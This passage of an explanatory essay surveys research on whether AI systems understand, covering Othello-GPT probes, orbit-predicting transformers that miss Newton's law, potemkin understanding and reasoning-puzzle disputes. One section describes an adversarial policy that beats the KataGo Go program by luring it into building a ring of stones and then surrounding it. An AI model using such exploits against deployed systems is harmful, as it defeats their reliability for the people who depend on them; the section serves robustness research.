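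Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a single puzzled reply would do for all of them. Block's own estimate leaves gibberish out. He put the number of grammatical 20-word sentences at 10³⁰, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumed that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. He noted that a tree of replies would avoid a lot of duplication, but conceded that such methods only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

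A physical system that copes with this much variety therefore cannot store a separate answer for each case. It has to work answers out, using procedures that each cover many cases. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, while instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. The instructions can replace the table because the products follow a pattern. Block's machine, by contrast, would not generalise at all, since its list already contains every case it could meet.

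This argument rules out pure memorisation, but the procedures that replace it might still be shallow. Block mentioned Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the father. This rule covers an enormous number of sentences and involves no model of fathers or fear. Block suggested that a modest table combined with a set of such tricks might do as well as most people in a conversation test.

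Block also imagined a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the motion of every particle in the philosopher's body. Its model would be extremely detailed, but it would represent particles, not the subject under discussion. Block thought that the computer would not be doing philosophy. Whether or not he was right, the example shows that we need to know what a system's model represents, as well as whether it has one.

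### Compression as the shadow of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann ask why people care about understanding. They argue that the concept serves as a proxy for robust competence, because people can check for understanding more quickly than they can observe the competence itself. For example, passengers cannot watch a pilot handle every possible emergency before they board, and a good record on routine flights may not show how the pilot would cope with an unusual one. But an examiner can ask the pilot to explain a principle or say what would happen if an engine failed.

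On their account, people who check for understanding are looking for a mental model that captures how the parts of a domain depend on one another. They therefore define understanding as something close to a world model and treat robust competence as its usual result. Explanation is a sign of such a model and a way of passing it on to others.

A good model also makes it possible to describe data more briefly, because nobody has to record what the model already predicts. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to record some data as they stand. Let L(M) be the number needed to write down a model, and L(D|M) the number needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

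L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

The very short rule "repeat AB" and a stopping point are enough to record a million letters that run ABABAB, but no rule makes a million random letters shorter to record.

Training a language model directly reduces L(D|M), because it lowers the average penalty of −log p per token. With logarithms to base 2, that penalty is the number of bits needed to record the token, given the model's prediction. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

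Some AI researchers conclude that compression is understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. To predict how a detective story ends, for example, a system would have to keep track of the clues, the lies and the motives.

Queloz and Beckmann think this goes too far. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades, and Johannes Kepler compressed those records into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed them by copying them out in shorthand. Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month, but the shorthand doesn't, because it exploits patterns in Brahe's notation rather than in the movements of the planets. Compression is thus the "shadow" of understanding, because every compression reflects a grasp of some pattern, but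 that pattern may be in how the data are written down rather than in what they describe.

Language models certainly compress text, so the more precise question is whether they do it by capturing patterns in the words, in the language or in the world that the text describes. Accurate predictions alone are not enough to answer this, so researchers have tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation.

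The proxy is also less reliable for machines than for people. Queloz and Beckmann say that humans, at least, find it hard to explain, predict and handle "what if" questions consistently without a model of the subject. A language model has trained on an enormous number of human explanations, so it may be able to produce a good one without modelling the subject. An examiner who would rightly trust a pilot after ten minutes of questions has weaker grounds for trusting a chatbot that gave the same answers.

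### The octopus and the crow

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. Its small talk is convincing until the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller argued that it could not give her useful advice.

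The story makes a claim about meaning, that the octopus cannot connect words with things, and a prediction about capability, that its imitation will break down when a new situation requires that connection. Chatbots now answer questions about bears and sticks quite sensibly, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because their training text contains far more about bears than the islanders' messages did.

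The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which a network learned about something it had only "overheard". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) introduces it with an analogy by Kenneth Li, one of the experiment's researchers. Two friends play the board game Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow that can hear them but cannot see the board starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. On the crow's perch, the friends find seeds laid out in a grid that matches their game. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

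Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Tracking an Othello game from the moves alone is hard because one move can flip discs in several directions, so a square's colour may change many times. The researchers withheld from training every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in those games.

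They then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probes were wrong in only 1.7 per cent of cases. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers altered the activity representing a particular disc, in effect changing its colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Another team found that a much simpler probe worked almost perfectly if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

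These results refute the claim that training on symbols alone can never produce a model of what the symbols describe. They do not show that ordinary text is enough for a good model of the world. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the list of moves determines the position completely, whereas text about the world is incomplete and often wrong. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts were good enough by then. It used that representation only to predict moves, so the representation is a borderline case of a world model as defined here. The experiment has no bearing on conscious grasp. Someone who thinks that the octopus lacks meaning because it has never experienced a bear can say the same about the crow and the board.

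### Evidence from inside language models

Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as part of a larger argument. They distinguish having a concept, keeping track of facts and grasping a principle, and they look for an internal mechanism behind each.

Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many descriptions and languages, or showed a picture of it. The strongest activity occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model produced.

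The clearest example of a principle comes from a much smaller network, which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

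By examining the weights, the researchers worked out what had changed. The network was treating each number as a rotation. To add a and b, it combined the two rotations, and it then gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

added up over five different values of k. For 55 + 71 and the correct answer 13, the expression in the inner brackets is 113, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 for every k. When k is 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is almost as good. But when k is 40, for example, it scores −0.61. Adding the scores for several values of k leaves the correct answer clearly ahead.

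The change from memorising to calculating happened consistently, but only when training also penalised large weights. This penalty favoured one compact rule over thousands of stored answers, as one would expect from Queloz and Beckmann's account of compression.

The network is a good test of the four senses of understanding. It generalised to new sums, but it could not explain them because it outputs only numbers, and it presumably had no conscious grasp of them. Its internal procedure matched the structure of the problem, though the network could use that procedure for only one task. Its competence was not very robust, because nothing in its training would help it with a 114-hour clock. So capability can generalise to new cases of the same kind without conscious grasp or explanation, but this example does not show that it can generalise without capturing the structure of the domain.

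Large language models are much messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general procedures. To add 36 and 59, for instance, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate the size of the answer and others to work out its final digits. In another case, researchers found a mechanism that correctly checked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but it was sometimes overwhelmed by others that responded to whether the statements sounded plausible. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruit.

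A language model may use a general procedure for one question and a shortcut for the next, and both may give the right answer. A single verdict on whether language models understand is therefore rather unhelpful. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one cannot tell from good performance, even over a wide range of tasks, which kind of mechanism produced it. The difference matters in new situations, because the general procedure is likely to keep working when the shortcut fails.

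### Understanding in a system and understanding of it

How much a system understands is separate from how well its makers understand it. The designers of a pocket calculator know exactly how it works, but the calculator has no understanding in any of the four senses. By contrast, the clock-arithmetic network had a compact rule for adding numbers, but nobody knew the rule until Nanda and colleagues worked it out. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish understanding *in* a model from understanding that people gain *with* it. A biologist can use a predicted protein structure without learning why the protein folds that way.

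Queloz and Beckmann offer an explanation of why capable systems are so hard for people to understand. In their account, forming a model involves a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, which they write as choosing M to minimise

L(D_future|M) + λL(M).

The first term is small if the model predicts new data well, the second is small if the model is simple, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. People have strong reasons to value simplicity. They need to work within limited memories, show others that they know what they are doing, and teach. Kepler's laws meet all three needs. None of these needs applies to a training procedure that rewards accurate prediction, so it need not favour a model that people can follow.

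The likely result is what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", in which a system predicts very well using a model too complicated to communicate. Their examples include many neural networks and large climate models. The comparison is limited, because scientists wrote the equations in a traditional climate model and mainly struggle to follow how those equations interact, whereas nobody wrote the rules in a neural network.

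We can't tell from a system's opacity whether it is weak or unable to handle new situations. A network that nobody can interpret may contain a good model of its domain, a collection of shortcuts, or both. But when its makers don't understand it, they are less able to foresee what it will do, which was Wiener's worry about learning machines. Nanda and colleagues could predict how their network would handle any sum because they had found its rule. The developers of a large language model have found only a few of the mechanisms inside it, so for most new situations they have to predict its behaviour from what it did in old ones.

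## Generalisation: what a model of planetary orbits did and did not learn

Physicists have known the law behind planetary motion since the seventeenth century, so researchers can train a network on orbits and check whether it has found that law or some other way of making the same forecasts. They can't do this for most of what language models do, because nobody can write down the correct model of the domain to compare the network with.

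Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is one of two fixed points that determine the ellipse's shape. Anyone who knows the ellipse, the planet's place on it and Kepler's rules for the planet's speed can forecast its position years ahead. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = GMm/r²,

where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion, which relate forces to changes in movement.

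Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the motion of planets about equally well. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Newton's law also applies to a cannonball, the tides and a rocket on its way to the moon. Kepler's ellipses don't carry over to these cases, because they describe only the path of a small body circling a much larger one. If a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine, it leaves its old ellipse, and calculating the new path requires knowing the forces on it. With Newton's law, an engineer can add the engine's thrust to the pull of gravity.

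### Accurate forecasts and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network's only task was to predict the next item. The network had 109 million weights, tiny by current standards. The simulation followed Newton's laws but ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is very weak compared with the sun's.

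The network forecast planetary motion very accurately in solar systems outside its training data. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets do not move.

If the network made these forecasts by using Newton's law, it should have been easy to adapt it to predict forces, which depend only on masses and distances. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to output forces instead of positions. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems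 produced five different laws of gravity. One of them was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance at all, which would make the sun's pull on a planet the same however far away the planet was.

These formulas indicate that the network's predictions followed no single simple law, but the network was probably not calculating the cosine of a cosine. The search program always returns some formula, and its building blocks included sines and cosines. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very basic learning method the true masses, positions and velocities. From that method's predictions, the search program recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were good enough for a learner that started from the right quantities.

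This control arguably had an unfair advantage, because the network had only the orbits to go on, and a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, and the two effects cancel out. Two details of the study partly answer this objection. The fine-tuning data included two true forces from every system in the test, and only the distance varied within a system. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The search program then found F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler than the other formulas but still wrong.

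The network could forecast orbits in new solar systems, which were new cases of the task it had trained on, without having learned Newton's law. But it could not use what it had learned for a new task about the same planets, and testing only its forecasts would not have revealed this.

### A test for what a system tends to learn

Predicting forces is only one possible new task, and a network might fail at it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test, so they measured the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when its data fit many rules. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8 if the rule is to double each time, or with 7 if the rule is to add one more each time. The numbers alone don't determine which rule is right, so any learner has to favour some rules over others. According to the "no free lunch" theorem,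 all learners do equally well on average across all possible rules. A learner does well in a particular domain because it favours the rules that hold there.

The test is called an inductive bias probe. Suppose that a network has trained on the movements of a lift, recorded as "up", "down" and "stay", and that the lift always starts on the ground floor. We want to know whether the network keeps track of the floor. The floor is the *state*, which is whatever matters about a situation according to the world model under test. The probe works as follows:

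1. Give each floor a random label, 0 or 1, and label a small number of records according to the floor where the lift ends up.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these records, then have it label some new ones.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh random labels, and compare how the copies label the same pairs of records.

The records "up, up, down" and "up" both leave the lift on the first floor, so a network that tracks the floor will always give them the same label. The record "up, up, stay" ends on the second floor, so its label should match theirs only by chance, about half the time. A network that merely counts the moves would do the opposite. It would treat the two records with three moves as the same and separate both from the record with one. With four sets of random labels, the results might be:

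| Pair of records | Same floor? | Matching labels if the network tracks the floor | Matching labels if it counts the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "up, up, down" and "up" | Yes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| "up, up, down" and "up, up, stay" | No | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Vafa and colleagues turn such comparisons into two scores. *Respecting state* is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and *distinguishing state* is high if inputs in different states tend to get different ones. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that gave every record the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

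They ran almost exactly this experiment with an object moving along a line of two to five positions. The networks scored well with few positions and worse as the number grew. With five, every network's top prediction was always a permitted move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after training on the same data. So networks that predicted equally well had quite different tendencies when learning something new.

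For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small sets of examples and compared its predictions with those of a learner with direct access to the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones, so its trouble extended beyond the force task.

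### Othello and the board inside the network

The results for the board game Othello seem to conflict with earlier work. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet a probe could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and changing the represented board changed the moves it predicted. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. After such a change, the network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors per board, compared with 2.59 if it had kept predicting moves for the original board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covered a wider range of models, some much larger, and reported more direct evidence that they represent the board.

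Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on Othello, and each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 per cent of the time. But on the probe, the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer that started the probe with random weights, with no earlier training on Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict legal moves had not made the transformer any more likely to use the state of the board in new tasks.

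The researchers suspected that it was relying on something coarser. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. One might expect this, because its training rewarded legal moves and gave no credit for details of the board that did not affect the next move.

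The two sets of findings are compatible, because a network's activity can contain information that the network does not use when it learns something else. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) decoded the state of the board from the network's activity with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, but their probes needed around 100,000 training examples. Vafa and colleagues gave each fine-tuned copy 100 examples and tested how it generalised from them.

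Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts late in a game, but it still relies partly on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared earlier in the model's processing than the complete board did, but changing the model's representation of the board still changed the moves.

Training on Othello helped with some new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better at such tasks. The failure to generalise was therefore only partial in Othello, and much milder than with the planets.

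### How design choices kept the law out

A network might fail to learn Newton's law because transformers cannot learn such laws from data, or because of how its designers set up the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence for the second explanation by changing the design in three steps.

They first examined how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word in a language. The network represented each token by a list of 768 numbers, which were random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their initial representations did not reflect this, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

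The network learned the spatial layout only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the trained network's representations that best matched the true coordinate. The match had an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit and random numbers score about 0. In the network's map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points. A network with such a poor map cannot easily work out the distance between a planet and its sun, which it needs to calculate the force. It could still forecast orbits well, because picking the right bin does not require knowing which other bins are nearby.

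In smaller experiments with a one-dimensional wave, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D. They found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires slightly more than twice as much data to keep the map equally good. At larger scales, the benefit of extra data grew much more slowly, while cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map. With so few bins, however, each one covers a large stretch of space, which makes forecasts less precise.

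Liu and colleagues next gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues concluded that the likely reason was an accumulation of small errors. The network forecast many steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, and after a while its planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this problem by restricting every prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues solved it by adding a moderate amount of random noise to the positions in training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. It then made better forecasts than the networks with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

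This network had learned something close to Kepler's law, but still not Newton's in any precise form. When it could use the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the length and width of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and forces less accurately, at about 0.9. It seems to have fitted an ellipse to the planet's past path and continued along the curve.

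Finally, Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions. Two are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's present place and, from the distance between them, its velocity. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, then roughly

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + a(Δt)².

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its present speed. The last term bends the path. In it, a is the acceleration due to gravity, which has size GM/r² and points towards the sun. When the network had only two positions to work from, its activity matched the gravitational forces almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999, while its match with the ellipses fell to about 0.9. Intermediate limits on the number of positions produced a gradual change from one kind of model to the other.

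This success depended on every sun in Liu and colleagues' data having the same mass. In the original study, the suns' masses differed by up to a factor of ten. A planet's path curves more sharply around a heavier sun, so if the mass is unknown, two positions do not determine the third, and the network would need at least one more to work out the strength of the sun's pull. The limit of two positions was therefore a hint suited to this particular problem, and the researchers could give it because they already knew the law they wanted the network to find.

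A general-audience summary of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that the key is to build in a few simple assumptions about the physical world, not to use more data or larger models. The experiments support the claim about assumptions, but they are weaker evidence that scale would never be enough, because extra data did improve the map of space, though with diminishing returns. They also refute the idea that transformers in general cannot represent Newtonian forces.

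### Why accuracy did not reveal the rule

The network that had learned ellipses made more accurate forecasts than the one that had learned forces, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse network's use of a long stretch of the orbit, which makes it less sensitive to errors in individual positions. A developer who tried both designs and kept the better forecaster would therefore have kept the one that had not learned Newton's law. Forecasting tests would not have revealed which network had learned the law, because both forecast well.

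This bears on Pinker's view that a system without understanding would be too inept to do much damage. The original orbit network lacked understanding in the sense of having a Newtonian world model, but it made very good forecasts for solar systems it had never encountered. It failed only when the task changed. An engineer who trusted it because of those forecasts and used it to plan a rocket's course could easily cause an accident.

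It is also unclear how much accurate forces would help the network that has them. Liu and colleagues expect a model built on the real mechanism to cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it on a new task. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which test for quantities the researchers chose in advance. The Othello results show that a network does not necessarily rely on everything a probe can find.

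### What small models can tell us about large ones

These networks are poor stand-ins for the most advanced AI systems because they are small and were trained only on orbits or moves in a game. A frontier language model was trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, so it does not need to discover the law from a list of positions. It can also write a program to test a formula, which the orbit network could not do. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether AI systems had so far made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

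His team also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, even though the prompt hinted at gravity by describing a planet orbiting the sun. This is weak evidence about what large models have learned, because the test was very small and the researchers could not fine-tune the models or run the full probe on them. All three models are also well out of date.

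*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a better chance to find unfamiliar laws. It tested them on 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, such as gravity that weakens at an unusual rate or invisible particles. The models could place test particles, watch how they moved and revise their ideas. To pass, a model had to forecast new movements accurately and explain the physics correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing half of the worlds when it had five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 made more accurate forecasts on average but passed only 36 per cent. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it tended to settle on a law early and adjust the numbers in it instead of reconsidering the law itself.

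*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws 118 problems from current research. One part of the study added new terms to a published formula and had each model work out the altered law by choosing what to measure in a simulation. A score of 50 meant recovering only the published formula, and 100 meant recovering the whole altered law. GPT-6 averaged 72, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored between 58 and 59. Large models can therefore sometimes find a law they could not have memorised, and they are getting better at it.

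Accuracy was still a bad guide to whether the models had found the right formula. In the other part of the study, the models proposed formulas for real data, and Huang and colleagues checked both how closely these fitted and whether they made scientific sense. When one model's formula fitted better than another's, it was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6 per cent of cases, counting ties as half, barely better than chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a peak that does not exist.

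## Brittle skill and new discovery: evidence from large systems

The orbit network predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly but failed when researchers tested it on forces. Much larger and more capable systems also have uneven abilities. Some programs that play a game better than any human lose to a trick that an amateur can learn, yet in autumn 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Some people infer from the failures that AI is too weak to be dangerous, while others think AI is dangerous because it fails in these ways.

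### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves, and the program then searches the positions those moves could lead to. Researchers measure the depth of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

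Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but not by playing Go well. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surround the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late. Letting KataGo search more did not solve the problem, because a stronger adversary could beat it even at ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

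KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the version from December 2023 still lost 65 per cent of its games, at 4,096 visits, to an adversary that researchers had trained further from an older one. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack as well. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, at 65,536 visits. Retraining made the attack harder but did not eliminate it. The new attacks also used rings, with different shapes inside them that a human could easily have handled.

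KataGo had probably learned something that works for the groups of stones in ordinary games, not a general rule about surrounded groups. The comparison with humans is slightly unfair, since nobody has ever held a champion's skills fixed and trained an opponent against them for millions of games. Such training might reveal blind spots in a champion too. But a person who lost to the same trick three times would start looking for it, whereas KataGo's weights stay fixed until its developer releases a new version.

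Despite this weakness, KataGo still beats anyone who doesn't know the trick, and players had used programs of this strength for years before anyone found it.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The best-known evidence of shallow competence in language models concerns the gap between explaining an idea and using it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by asking why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

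Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if only people who have understood the concept can answer all of them correctly. A language model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person does could pass the keystone and still get other questions about the concept wrong. They call such a failure a *potemkin*. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that its lines did not rhyme.

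To measure how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was a definition. The models then had to classify examples, produce examples of their own and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is

wrong answers ÷ all answers,

counting only the concepts that a model had defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half the answers right, the researchers doubled the result, so that a rate of 1 means no better than guessing.

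The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Their average potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is double the error rate, so the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed at two in five of the producing and editing tasks, which used a concept they had just defined.

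The argument's weakest part is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Students often recite a definition of Pareto optimality and then fail to construct a game that illustrates it, which is why teachers set exercises. Some answers were also matters of judgement. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a competent person could disagree with some of the labels.

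The results give little support to another possible defence of the models, that most of them had no chance to draft and correct their answers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a rate of 0.39 for producing examples, close to the average, and 0.52 for editing them, as bad as any model in the study. All seven models are now well out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. The point about exams is less dated. A high score on a test designed for people is good evidence about a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's.

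### What a failed test can show

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 moves and 15 discs need 32,767. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Supplying the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

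Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had measured something else. The longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote it.

This reply explains the failures on the largest puzzles better than those at around eight discs, where some models already did badly and the solution would have fitted easily. But accuracy might fall steeply even if a model knows the procedure, because the chance of a slip grows with the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the 127 moves for seven discs without a slip is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28 per cent. For eight discs, which take 255 moves, it is 0.99²⁵⁵, or about 8 per cent. A person writing out 255 moves by hand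 might slip as well, and we would not conclude that they did not understand the puzzle.

Slips cannot explain every failure in the study, however. One model solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the model had probably met far more solutions to it during training. This pattern suggests that the model's skill depends on familiarity.

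Tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe, have produced a similar dispute. Keller and Eisenmann describe a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model still answered "chocolate". Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies, so the model's difficulty seems to have been partly in working out that the person could see the popcorn, rather than in keeping track of beliefs.

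Even the software used to run a test can hide an ability. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case from ARC, a series of tests built on unfamiliar puzzles. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from what the model could read. When researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with the same weights, and it produced a sixth as much output.

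A failure can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the test did not bring it out. Success is less ambiguous, provided the model had not memorised the answers. This difference matters for safety because a model that fails a test of whether it can help with a cyberattack has failed in only one set-up, and an attacker can try others.

### A proof with a new construction

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics produced by one internal model. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had the model try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) puts the number of formally verified proofs at about 300.

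One of these results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns equations such as

x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1, x₁ − x₃ = 3,

where each unknown is a whole number from 0 to 4 and the arithmetic wraps round after 4, as on a clock with five hours. The first two equations imply that x₁ − x₃ is 2, which contradicts the third, so no choice of values satisfies more than two of them. Real problems of this kind may have millions of equations, and the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) compares them to the conflicting seating requests of wedding guests.

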